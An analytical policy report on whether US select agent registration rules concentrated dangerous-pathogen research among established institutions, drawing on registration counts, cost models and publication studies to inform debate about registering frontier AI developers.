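# Did registration of dangerous pathogen research concentrate the field among incumbents, and what would registration do to frontier AI?

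## What do the pathogen rules require, and how would concentration show?

A select agent is a microorganism or toxin that the United States government has listed as a potentially severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The list includes Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus, the toxin ricin and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Since 2003, an institution has needed a certificate to keep a select agent. The certificate comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the federal health and agriculture departments run jointly. Certificate holders, known as registered entities, include universities, companies, government agencies and hospitals. According to the program's annual report, there were 230 registered entities at the end of 2024, and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents.

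Rules like these can change who does the research as well as how safely they do it. If only large, established institutions can afford to comply, the field will concentrate among incumbents, those already working in it when the rules took effect. Proposals to register the companies that train the most capable AI models, or the owners of the computing clusters they train on, raise the same worry. Two decades of experience with the pathogen rules provide a way to test it.

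### How the rules grew

The first rule followed a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbial cultures. He used falsified letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious when he called to complain about the delivery, and police later found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015) tells this story in *Pathogen Security*. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and co-chaired the committee that designed the government's response.

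Congress wrote that response into the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996. The resulting CDC regulation, *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996), took effect in April 1997. It required only facilities that shipped or received one of 42 listed agents to register with the CDC and meet safety standards. A laboratory that had isolated its own anthrax years earlier and never shipped any did not have to register.

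That gap became a practical problem in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, killing five. FBI investigators asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, particularly the strain in the letters. Morse explains that the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had sent or received the bacterium since April 1997.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. Restricted persons include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with serious criminal convictions and most nationals of countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended registration, which had covered only transfers, to possession and use. It also gave the government power to inspect and required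 the agriculture department to draw up a matching list of agents that threaten animals and plants.

An interim rule, the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), set out the detailed requirements and took effect in stages between February and November 2003. It phased in some duties for laboratories that already held agents so that their projects could continue. This gave incumbents a few extra months to comply, but that advantage would hardly matter ten years later. A second interim rule let institutions work under provisional certificates while background checks were under way. The final version, the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), permanently replaced the transfer-only rule on 18 April 2005.

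The 2005 rule applied the same controls to every listed agent, regardless of its potential as a weapon. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. An executive order of July 2010 required the division, and the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created the Tier 1 category for the agents most dangerous if misused. Tier 1 initially covered 13 agents, including anthrax, plague and Ebola.

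Institutions that hold Tier 1 agents must meet every ordinary requirement and several more. Many of the additions concern insiders, because investigators had by then traced the 2001 spores to what was presumably a federal laboratory. The institution must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. It must also give yearly briefings on insider threats and enrol staff in an occupational health programme. *Select Agents and Toxins*, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), currently requires three security barriers, one of them constantly monitored, and an intrusion alarm wherever nobody is present. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they arrive. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered entities, just over half, held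 a Tier 1 agent.

The last large addition to the rules came in January 2017, when HHS, the health department, set new requirements for inactivation, the killing of an agent so that researchers can study it safely. Killed material is exempt from the rules, but a laboratory must now use a validated procedure to kill it, confirm with a viability test that it is dead, and review the procedure every year. Any sample that leaves the laboratory must carry a certificate signed by the lead scientist. A laboratory that needs only killed material can work without registering if a registered laboratory kills the agent and certifies it.

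### How an institution registers

An applicant fills in a form that describes its facility, the agents it wants, the work it plans, where that work will happen and who will have access. The applicant also names a Responsible Official, who has authority to act for the institution and is physically present on the site.

The FBI then carries out security risk assessments, which are electronic records checks, on the Responsible Official and everyone who will have access to the agents. At a company, it also checks anyone who owns half or more of the business or manages its select agent work. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from the check on the institution itself, but their staff are still checked. Few people fail. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 personal approvals, new and renewed, while the FBI identified 18 restricted persons. The check may well deter some people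 from applying, who would not appear in these figures.

Next, inspectors visit the site and review the institution's plans for security, biosafety and incident response. If all is in order, the programme issues a certificate. Under the eCFR text, the certificate covers only one physical location, named agents and named activities, for at most three years. Personal approvals also expire after three years. The holder needs permission for any change to what the certificate covers, such as adding a room, an agent or a new line of work. The programme approved 960 such amendments in 2024, and more than half modified the description of work already authorised. Agents may be sent only to other registered entities, and each shipment needs prior authorisation. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. They made 196 inspections in 2024, and in 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business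 days after an inspection to issue its final report.

Registration can take years. The programme had 15 new applications under consideration during 2024, two of them dating from 2019. It approved seven, applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of December. The annual report does not explain the delays, and its figures do not distinguish applicants still building their laboratories from those waiting for review.

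Leaving is simpler. An institution giving up its certificate must document that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered entity. To rejoin later, it must apply as a newcomer. An institution that does little work one year therefore has some reason to keep its certificate, so the register can include members that are barely active.

### Why this registration is a licence

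Notification means telling a regulator about an activity. Registration means going on the regulator's list, sometimes subject to conditions. Licensing means needing the regulator's permission before starting.

Parts of the pathogen rules require only notification. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample needs no certificate, as long as it reports the find and destroys the sample or passes it to a registered entity, usually within seven days. In 2024 the programme received 1,484 reports of agents identified in diagnostic work, some from registered entities. The 2012 revision also used notification as a first step for three newly regulated viruses. Everyone who held one had to tell the CDC by 4 December 2012, and holders without a registration had until April 2013 to comply in full.

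Since 2003, everyone else has needed government approval, not just registration, to possess a select agent. The government must first inspect the institution, vet its people and issue a certificate, which it can refuse, suspend or revoke. A refusal stands while the applicant appeals. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 175b*, a restricted person who possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison, and it is a crime to transfer an agent to someone the sender knows is unregistered. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no other federal system of laboratory biosafety or biosecurity oversight with enforceable legal penalties. The policies on dual-use research of concern, for instance, work mainly through conditions on federal grants.

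Even if licensing concentrated pathogen research, a duty to file a form with a regulator would not necessarily concentrate AI development, because a form costs far less than a guarded building. The reverse inference is stronger. If rules this demanding left pathogen research open, lighter rules ought to leave AI development open too, at least where the two fields are otherwise similar.

### What would count as concentration

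Concentration is the degree to which a few institutions do most of a field's work. It can show in the number of institutions, the rate at which new ones enter, and the share of the work that the largest ones do. These measures can change independently, but arguments about regulation often mistakenly treat a fall in the number of institutions as proof that entry has slowed and the largest institutions' share has grown.

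The yearly change in the number of registered entities does not measure how open the field is to newcomers. The number rose by four in 2024, because seven entities joined and three withdrew. It would have stayed the same in a closed field where nobody joined or left, and also in a wide-open field where twenty joined and twenty left.

For shares, economists use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each participant's share:

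H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The index equals 1 when a single institution does everything and 1/N when N institutions do equal amounts. Squaring the shares gives large institutions most of the weight. In a field of ten laboratories where five do 18% of the work each and five do 2% each, the index is 5 × 0.18² + 5 × 0.02² = 0.164. If the five small laboratories leave and their work passes evenly to the others, each remaining laboratory does 20% and the index becomes 5 × 0.20² = 0.20. The number of laboratories has halved, but the index has risen by only about a fifth. Its reciprocal, which gives the number of equal-sized laboratories that would produce the same index, falls from 6.1 to 5. The departures barely change who dominates, though they may still be a loss, since small laboratories may do unusual work or train people.

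Concentration can also rise while the number of laboratories stays the same. Ten laboratories with a 10% share each have an index of 0.10. If one grows to 55% while the other nine shrink to 5% each, the index more than triples, to 0.325.

Calculating the index requires each institution's share, but the programme's annual report gives the number of approved people only by type of institution. Those figures put the minimum for the whole field, measured in approved people, at about 0.006, which assumes that all institutions of the same type are equal in size. Real differences within each type can only raise the index, by an unknown amount. The minimum can be much higher in narrower fields. Only eight entities had approval in 2024 for work at biosafety level 4, the maximum containment that viruses such as Ebola require, so the index for that work cannot be lower than 0.125, regardless of the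 rules.

Any count of institutions also depends on which agents the government lists. The law requires a review of the list at least every two years, and setting the cut-off involves judgement. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, scored 73 pathogens on 15 criteria and found some close to any threshold they tried. The three *Brucella* species, bacteria that infect livestock and people, were among the agents that entities most often registered with the CDC in 2024, but a revision that took effect in January 2025 removed them from the list. A laboratory that held no other listed agent could give up its certificate and continue the same experiments, so the count can fall even if no one leaves the field. One entity may also contain many laboratories, so two neighbouring institutes that merge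 their registrations reduce the count by one even if all their research continues.

### Why fixed costs favour size

People usually expect concentration because much of the cost of compliance does not grow with the amount of work. An institution with five researchers and one with fifty both need a Responsible Official, three written plans, yearly drills and a yearly inspection of their own rooms. For a Tier 1 agent, both also need the barriers and the alarm. The duties apply to every agent on the certificate, even one the institution does not currently hold. Other costs, such as training, records checks and suitability assessments, do rise with headcount.

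Call the fixed cost F, the cost per person v and the number of people n. The total is F + vn, so the cost per head is

F/n + v

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $300,000 a year and v is $2,000. An institution with ten people then pays $32,000 per person, and one with a hundred pays $5,000. If the work is worth $12,000 per person to the institution after other costs, it breaks even at F/(12,000 − v), or 30 people. A smaller institution would do better to leave the field or not enter it.

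The programme's 2024 figures suggest which types of institution would be most exposed. For each type, the table divides the number of approved people by the number of institutions and applies the same invented costs. The averages include technicians and support staff, and are approximate because the annual report rounds its percentages.

| Type of institution | Share of entities | Access approvals | Approvals per entity | Illustrative cost per head |
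|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local government | 29% | 972 | 15 | $22,000 |
| Commercial | 17% | 1,221 | 31 | $11,700 |
| Academic | 36% | 3,517 | 42 | $9,100 |
| Private non-profit | 5% | 752 | 65 | $6,600 |
| Federal government | 13% | 2,763 | 92 | $5,300 |

This arithmetic implies that state and local laboratories should leave first, but they may well not, because a laboratory whose job is to diagnose outbreaks cannot weigh its certificate against profit the way a company can. The model describes a pressure, and an institution's response to it depends on its purpose.

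The rules reduce some of the pressure toward concentration. Most of them don't apply to an investigator who keeps no more than 1,000 mg of ricin, or 1 mg of botulinum toxin. Security plans must fit the risk at each site, so F can vary between sites. And because a certificate covers a single location, a university with laboratories in two distant towns needs two certificates and pays much of F twice, which reduces the advantage of being large.

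Within one location, though, any number of laboratories can share the cost. A new professor at a university that already has a certificate adds roughly v to the university's costs, while a new institution must pay F before it can begin. The model therefore predicts that the rules would deter new institutions much more than new researchers, so a field could keep attracting young scientists while the list of places where they can work stays the same or shrinks. The model also assumes that the institution pays F itself. If a grant or a government department pays for the barriers and alarms, small laboratories have much less reason to leave.

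## Did the number of registered laboratories fall?

The number of registered entities fell by more than 40%, from over 400 at the end of 2012 to 230 at the end of 2024. It had been growing before that, although the rules were already in force. Since 2015, five institutions have left for every one that joined.

### The count, year by year

Federal Select Agent Program (2016) contains the programme's first annual statistics, which cover 2015. Earlier counts come from occasional official statements, which do not all cover the same institutions.

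| Date | Registered entities | Approved people | People per entity | What the entity count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | 324 | – | – | CDC registrations only |
| September 2009 | 388 | 13,609 | 35 | Both departments |
| End of 2012 | Over 400 | – | – | Both departments, rounded |
| End of 2014 | 314 | – | – | Worked back from the 2015 figures |
| January 2015 | 347 | – | – | Unclear |
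| End of 2015 | 291 | – | – | Both departments |
| End of 2016 | 276 | 9,663 | 35 | Both departments |
| End of 2017 | 263 | 9,916 | 38 | Both departments |
| End of 2018 | 253 | – | – | Both departments |
| End of 2023 | 226 | – | – | Both departments |
| End of 2024 | 230 | 8,902 | 39 | Both departments |

The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2017, the 2018 figure from one of its infographics, and the last two rows from its report for 2024. The May 2008 figure excludes entities registered with the agriculture department, so the nearest comparison is with the 193 entities for which the CDC was the lead agency in 2024. By that comparison, the number fell 40%.

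The January 2015 figure of 347 entities does not fit the figures around it. The first annual report listed 27 withdrawals and two new registrations during 2015, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Erratum* (2016) raised the new registrations to four. The count of 291 at the end of 2015 therefore implies 291 + 27 − 4 = 314 entities at the end of 2014, 33 fewer than 347.

Double counting might explain the gap. In 2015, 51 institutions held agents from both departments' lists, and adding the two registers together could have counted many such institutions twice. Or the 347 may have been months out of date when it appeared. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, but 314 is the safer starting point because it belongs to the same series as the later counts. That series has also had mistakes. The original report for 2015 put the share of entities registered for Tier 1 agents at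 81%, which an erratum corrected to 51%.

Counts of people are even easier to misread. An opening statement at a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2018) described a programme overseeing 276 registered laboratories and almost 4,000 individuals. The 276 were institutions, not laboratories. The 4,000 matches the 3,982 approvals that the programme granted during 2016, but approvals last three years, and 9,663 were in force at the end of 2016. Comparing the hearing's figure with the 13,609 people in September 2009 would give a fall of 70%, when the actual fall was 29%.

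The 2025 count of registered entities is still missing. CDC's web page *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* lists the programme's June 2026 summary of inspection reports but no annual report for 2025. The summary implies about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196 the year before. A lapse in government funding limited the programme's work for 43 days that autumn, so the drop in inspections does not show that institutions left. The 2025 count will be the first to reflect the removal of the *Brucella* species from the select agent list.

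### The missing first years, and the building boom

The earliest count in the table dates from five years after the rules took effect, so it may miss the largest change. An institution that had a few vials in a freezer in 2002 could have destroyed them or given them away and never appeared on the register.

Forecasts made in 2002 of how many institutions the rules would affect ranged from 200–250 to more than 1,500. By September 2009, 388 had registered. If the high forecast was right, more than a thousand institutions gave up their agents, and 2003 saw by far the biggest exit in the field's history. If the low forecast was right, few or none did, and the number of institutions then grew by more than half in six years.

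There appears to be no published count of the institutions that gave up their agents in 2003, so it is unclear which of these two histories is right. A count from the first year would also need careful reading, because it might include institutions that held only provisional certificates.

Growth after 2003 is easier to explain. After the anthrax letters, Congress raised the biodefence research budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, from tens of millions of dollars a year to well over a billion. The agency also helped universities pay to build two national maximum-containment laboratories, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, and about a dozen regional laboratories one containment level below. These grants covered part of the fixed cost that might otherwise have kept an institution out.

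The growth up to 2012 therefore shows that the field could expand under the rules while the government was paying for much of the expansion, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened without the money. A building grant comes only once, whereas guards, maintenance and training cost money every year, so some contraction was likely once the boom ended, with or without new rules.

The steepest fall came soon afterwards. The number of registered entities fell by more than a fifth in two years, from over 400 at the end of 2012 to 314 at the end of 2014, and then by another 27% over the next ten years. If the 2012 figure was too high for the same reason as the 347, the early fall was smaller, perhaps 15%, but still quick. It coincided with the 2012 revision, which both changed the list of agents and added the Tier 1 rules, so we can't separate their effects by timing.

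### How many joined and how many left

The annual reports from 2015 onwards make it possible to separate new registrations from withdrawals. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew, 27 of them in 2015 and 78 in the following nine years. Over those nine years the register shrank by only 61, from 291 to 230, so there were 17 new registrations.

The yearly reports that give both the number of entities that joined and the number that left are consistent with this. In 2016, one entity joined and 16 left, reducing the total from 291 to 276. In 2017, two joined and 15 left, reducing it to 263. The rates in the table below are yearly averages, as a share of the entities registered at the start of each period.

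| Period | New registrations | Withdrawals | Entry rate | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 27 | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| 2016 | 1 | 16 | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 2017 | 2 | 15 | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| 2018–2023 | 7 | 44 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Whole decade | 21 | 105 | | |

The row for 2018–2023 is calculated by subtraction from the totals and assumes that every departure was a withdrawal. If the programme also revoked one or two certificates in those years, the number of new registrations would be one or two higher.

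The small number of new entrants is the clearest sign in the record that the field consists mostly of incumbents. At most 21 of the 230 entities on the register at the end of 2024 had joined since the start of 2015, or about two a year in a country with hundreds of research universities. At least 209 (91%) had been registered for all ten years.

Departures fell from 27 in 2015 to an average of about seven a year from 2018 to 2023, and to three in 2024. This could be because the institutions with the weakest reasons to hold a certificate left first, or because whatever was pushing institutions out eased. Most departing institutions that gave a reason told the programme that they no longer needed the agents.

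The entry rate was low mainly because few institutions applied. The programme approved all four applications it reported for 2015 and, by the end of 2017, all three it received in 2016. It received none in 2017, and it refused none of the 15 under consideration in 2024. We can't tell from the register why so few applied, because it records neither the institutions that dropped the idea after pricing the guards and alarms nor those that never wanted to study plague.

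### How long newcomers waited

The seven approvals of 2024 equalled the total for the previous six years, but they mostly cleared a backlog. Only one of the seven applications had arrived in 2024. Four dated from 2023, one from 2022 and one from 2019. Just three institutions applied in 2024, the same number as in 2016 and at most half as many as in 2023.

The applicant from 2019 had waited at least four years and possibly almost six. Another institution that applied in 2019 withdrew in 2024, after at least four years. At the end of 2024, two applications from 2022 and two from 2023 were still open. The programme had earlier been quicker, or had easier cases. In 2017 it approved the last two applications from 2016, and it began 2018 with none pending.

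These waits are longer than the typical one because the backlog leaves out applications that the programme approved in the calendar year they arrived. Calculating the average wait would require the dates of every application, which the annual reports do not give.

Even so, the risk of a long wait affects newcomers and incumbents differently. A university that already has a certificate can ask to amend it, and in 2024 the programme approved 126 amendments that added a new line of work and 117 that removed an old one. Institutions already in the field accounted for the overwhelming majority of new work that year. An institution without a certificate has to wait before it can start at all, which is hard to do on a research grant that lasts three or five years.

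### Did the remaining institutions take a larger share?

The register could shrink and gain few newcomers while the field still consisted of many similar-sized institutions. The simplest test of concentration is the average number of approved people per entity. If small institutions had been leaving and their staff or projects had moved to large ones, that average should have risen.

Between 2009 and 2016, the numbers of registered entities and people both fell by 29%, so the average stayed at 35 people per entity. This is weak evidence against concentration, because the average could also have stayed the same if small institutions left while large ones cut staff.

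Between 2016 and 2024 the register lost a net 46 entities but only 761 people. That is about 17 people for each entity lost, less than half the average per entity, which rose to 39. Either the institutions that left were small or the ones that stayed were growing, and both would shift the field towards larger institutions. The size of the shift depends on how people are counted. One person can have approval at two institutions, so in 2024 the programme counted 8,902 people but 9,225 approvals. Its totals for 2016 and 2017 may include some people twice. If so, it is fairer to use approvals for 2024, which gives an average of 40 per entity.

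The mix of institutions has changed little, and the programme describes the proportions as consistent since 2015. But the number of registered institutions of every type fell, with universities declining the least.

| Type of institution | End of 2015 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 93 | 82 | −12% |
| State and local government | 85 | 66 | −22% |
| Commercial | 52 | 39 | −25% |
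| Private non-profit | 17 | 12 | −29% |
| Federal government | 44 | 31 | −30% |
| All | 291 | 230 | −21% |

The fixed-cost model predicted the heaviest losses among state and local laboratories, but federal institutions, which have the largest staffs, lost a larger proportion. This comparison is somewhat biased against the model because the table omits the 27 entities that left during 2015, 15 of which were state or local. With those departures included, the numbers of state and federal institutions each fell by about a third. Staff size therefore does not predict departures well, at least when comparing types of institution.

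Companies come closest to the concentration that people worry about. About 48 were registered at the end of 2017, with 1,090 approved people between them. By the end of 2024 there were 39, with 1,221 approved people. The number of companies fell by nearly a fifth, while the average number of approved people per company rose by more than a third, from 23 to 31. Companies were the only type of institution where the number of approved people grew. The figures don't show whether one large contractor expanded or many companies did.

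The minimum value of the Herfindahl index, calculated by type of institution as before and measured in approved people, rose 18%, from about 0.0049 in 2017 to 0.0058 in 2024. The fall in the number of entities would have raised it by 14% even if their relative sizes had not changed. Most of the rise therefore reflects the smaller number of entities, and only a little reflects approved people becoming more concentrated in the types of institution that were already large. Because this is only the minimum, the true index could have moved differently.

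Eight institutions had approval for biosafety level 4, which covers the most dangerous work, in both 2017 and 2024. Five were federal, two academic and one private non-profit in each year. The number approved for level 3, one step down, fell from 207 to 181. Institutions with Tier 1 agents, which are under the strictest security rules, fell by 20%, from 148 at the end of 2015 to 119 in 2024, while the rest of the register fell by 22%.

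The programme approved 463 transfers of agents between institutions in 2015 and 231 in 2024. Nearly all of this fall happened in a single year, with the total down to 260 by 2016, so the halving is weaker evidence of decline than it first appears. Since then, transfers have declined more slowly than the number of entities, and the ratio has stayed close to one transfer per entity per year.

The unusual year seems to have been 2015. Laboratories reported 304 identifications of highly pathogenic bird flu to the agriculture department that year and only eight the next, so an outbreak probably accounts for some of the extra shipments. It cannot account for most of them, because transfers approved by the CDC, which does not regulate bird flu, fell by 149 between 2015 and 2016, while those approved by the agriculture department fell by 54. Departing institutions may also have added shipments in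 2015 by passing on their stocks, but there were only 27 of them, so they would have needed to ship a great deal to explain the rest.

Activity can be spread unevenly across registered entities, so a certificate of registration is a poor measure of how much work an institution does. At most 67 of the 230 entities were due to receive an agent under a transfer approved in 2024. The other 163 or more were not necessarily idle, since a laboratory can work for years from its own stocks.

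No published data, including these figures, show the share of the work done by any single institution. The totals by type would be the same whether the five largest entities employed a tenth of the approved people or half of them. The programme's database records the approved people and agents at every registered entity, so the programme could calculate the index for each year and publish it without naming anyone.

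## Did new researchers keep entering, and did output hold up?

Papers list researchers and their institutions, so publications can show changes that a count of certificates misses. In the years after 2002, new researchers entered anthrax and Ebola research, and the field published more papers, from a wider range of institutions. But many newcomers did not stay, and each paper cost the government several times as much as before.

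Most of this evidence comes from a study that M. Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez, Francisco Veloso and Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University published in May 2010. In CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), a summary from the university's partnership with Portugal, Casman said that the new laws had not driven scientists away or left a few institutions in control of the remaining research, both of which some people had expected.

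### How the study worked

Dias and colleagues compared the literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of infections in hospital patients that is not on the select agent list. Any change that affected research on all three organisms, such as rising salaries, probably had little to do with the rules. If only research on the two regulated organisms changed, the cause might be the rules or some other difference between those organisms and *Klebsiella*.

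Many papers about anthrax can be written without possessing dangerous bacteria. Morse explains that the team corrected for papers outside the rules, such as review articles. The team also looked separately at "live-pathogen" research, which for anthrax means work that requires possessing viable, virulent bacteria. Laboratories can usually study a single anthrax protein or a harmless vaccine strain without a certificate, so the rules should have mainly affected live-pathogen work.

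The funding figures came from CRISP, the National Institutes of Health's register of research it funded, and RaDIUS, the RAND Corporation's database of federal research spending. The team divided the number of papers by the millions of dollars awarded. They also interviewed researchers by telephone to check whether the findings matched individual experience.

### New authors arrived, and many did not stay

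Morse reports that, even after the correction for exempt papers, the number of papers published each year increased markedly once the rules were in force. The number of researchers writing them also grew.

The best evidence on entry concerns live-pathogen research, which required a certificate. After controlling for funding, Dias and colleagues found that new scientists had entered this field since the laws passed, but they found no such influx in the *Klebsiella* literature. This is fairly strong evidence that the rules did not close the field to individuals. The rules may still have deterred some people. The anthrax letters brought the subject attention as well as funding, and more scientists might have entered if entry had been easier.

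An author who is new to the anthrax literature may already be an established scientist. In 2009 the National Academies, which advise the US government, described 11 regional research centres for biodefence and emerging diseases. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the National Institutes of Health that funds most of this work, had supported them since 2003. Nearly 500 principal investigators at almost 300 institutions took part, and most of these investigators were new to biodefence. Principal investigators lead their own research groups, so the newcomers were mostly established scientists who had moved from neighbouring subjects.

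Many of the almost 300 institutions that participated in the centres probably never held a select agent. Only 388 entities were registered in September 2009, including companies, federal agencies and state laboratories. If universities and private non-profits made up the same share of the register as in 2015, they accounted for about 150 of these. So if most of the participating institutions were universities and research institutes, many must have worked without a certificate. They could have studied killed material, harmless strains or diseases not on the list.

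Dias and colleagues also found that authors in select agent research turned over faster after 2002, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. *Klebsiella* laboratories have students too, so their leaving explains the difference only if select agent laboratories had taken on unusually many. They may well have, because a laboratory with a large new grant can hire students faster than it can create permanent posts.

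The rules could also have shortened careers by delaying researchers' access to laboratories. Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that when the virologist Lisa Hensley arrived at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland in 1998, it took about a month to get clearance for the maximum-containment laboratory. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a lower-level laboratory to begin training, which would use up at least a quarter of a two-year research post. The delay included psychological and medical tests. The Army also added its own rules, so civilian universities may have been quicker.

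Turnover affects concentration because the people who stay are the ones who eventually run laboratories. If 20 new researchers stay in a field each year, its permanent membership grows at the same rate whether 100 entered or 40. The influx shows that people could get in, but we would need to know how many stayed, and where, to tell whether the field gained many new leaders.

Morse thinks scientists who had worked with these agents before the rules may have resented the changes, while those who entered afterwards may have been more accepting. If so, complaints from incumbents may exaggerate how much the rules put off newcomers. Complaints could also understate the effect, because anyone put off altogether would not have been in the field to complain.

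### More institutions, and no gatekeepers

The team measured collaboration by linking organisations whose researchers had written a paper together. After 2002, both the anthrax and Ebola networks grew to include more organisations, and collaboration between organisations increased. Research did not become centralised around a few gatekeeper institutions.

A gatekeeper is an institution that others have to go through. Suppose nine universities each publish anthrax papers with the same Army laboratory and never with each other. Every link in the network then runs through the laboratory, and a university that falls out with it has no other partner. If the universities start publishing together, they no longer depend on the laboratory, even if it still publishes the most papers.

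No institution became indispensable, although restricting access to pathogens could plausibly have produced gatekeepers. A scientist without a certificate who wants results from live anthrax needs a partner who has one, so the rules give certificate holders something to trade. This may explain some of the growth in collaboration. Military institutions, which had long experience with both pathogens, collaborated more in live research on each. But scientists looking for a certified partner had plenty of choice while the register was growing, which may be why they didn't come to depend on any one institution.

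The networks' growth is less informative than it appears, because a field that publishes more papers will tend to list more institutions even if the same few do most of the work. An institution that contributed a statistical analysis also counts as a member, just like one that infected the animals. The finding about gatekeepers is more useful because it concerns how the links are arranged as well as how many there are.

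Neither finding measures each institution's share of the work. One institution could write half the papers even in a network with no gatekeepers. The study is therefore good evidence that institutions outside the established centres could take part, but weaker evidence that the largest ones did not pull further ahead.

### Foreign partners

After 2002, papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola and less common for anthrax, but the anthrax decline was in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Some foreign institutions stopped collaborating with American anthrax researchers, while others collaborated with them more closely.

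The decline came in the part of anthrax research that the possession rules affected least, which is odd if those rules caused it. Institutions may have been more cautious than the law required. Morse also points out that the team did not establish whether difficulty in getting export licences was a significant factor. These licences permit sending controlled material or equipment abroad, and they are required separately from the select agent rules.

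Press coverage made the effect sound broader than it was. Grant quoted Casman as saying that collaborations between American and foreign authors "were inhibited", and applied this to Ebola as well as anthrax, but the number of joint papers on Ebola had grown. The interviews help explain the discrepancy. Researchers told the team that the rules had not affected their research partnerships, and most thought that collaboration and the range of expertise in the field had increased. But they also said that restrictions on access to laboratories and on moving organisms, particularly to and from foreign partners, had made working together much slower and more tedious.

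Hensley gave Grant the example of a US soldier who caught Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Afghanistan and died of it in 2009. A German institute received his body for study, and Hensley's laboratory spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus, without success. She attributed part of the difficulty to other countries, which had adopted strict laws like the American ones and become hesitant to share samples. A count of joint papers would not show this kind of delay unless the partners gave up.

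### What each paper cost

The largest effect in the study was a fall in the number of papers per million dollars of funding. The table gives the averages Morse reports for the periods before and after 2002, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1m, before | Papers per $1m, after | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Rise in cost | Rise relative to control |
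|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5-fold | – |

Dias and colleagues summarized this as an approximately two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. That range is close to the raw rise for each agent and doesn't adjust for the control, *Klebsiella*. The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, without any select agent rules, so the last column gives fairer figures by dividing each agent's rise by the control's.

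Some press accounts obscured the need for this adjustment. Moseman's *Discover* article, *Study*, quoted *Scientific American* as saying that the figures for the control, *Klebsiella* research, had stayed the same, but they fell from 26 to 17 papers per million dollars. The mistake may have come from the results on authors, where *Klebsiella* research showed neither the influx nor the higher turnover.

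The adjusted figures are still imprecise. The published averages are rounded to whole numbers, so a 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. With rounding alone, the relative rise could be between 2.9-fold and 4.8-fold for anthrax, and between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold for Ebola. Morse says the team recognised that the data were soft.

### How much of the extra cost came from the rules

Researchers told Casman that laboratories were spending research money on guards, security cameras and walls, and that paperwork had doubled the time some work took. Staff had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Martin Hugh-Jones, who coordinated an anthrax working group for the World Health Organization, told Grant that it was becoming "grossly impossible" to do meaningful research.

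If all research took twice as long and labour were the only expense, each paper would cost twice as much. That would more than explain the 1.5-fold relative rise for Ebola, but it would leave a further 1.9-fold rise for anthrax unexplained. For the rules to explain the full 3.7-fold rise for anthrax, compliance would have to take about 73 cents of every dollar (1 − 1/3.7 = 0.73). It is hard to believe that record-keeping and guards took that much across an entire field.

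Morse raises several other explanations. The study did not consider the kind of research being funded, the rising price of laboratory animals, including primates, or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. These objections are serious because the control, *Klebsiella*, can't correct for them. Researchers can study it in ordinary laboratories, so the cost of keeping infected monkeys in high containment has little effect on its figures.

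The timing strengthens this argument. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, began accepting animal studies as evidence that a drug or vaccine works in cases where testing it on people would be unethical. Researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers with inhaled anthrax or Ebola, so developers of treatments now had a strong reason to run large animal trials. Such a trial can cost a great deal and produce only one paper, or none if a company uses the results only in its application for approval. So papers per dollar would fall even if the government were getting the research it wanted.

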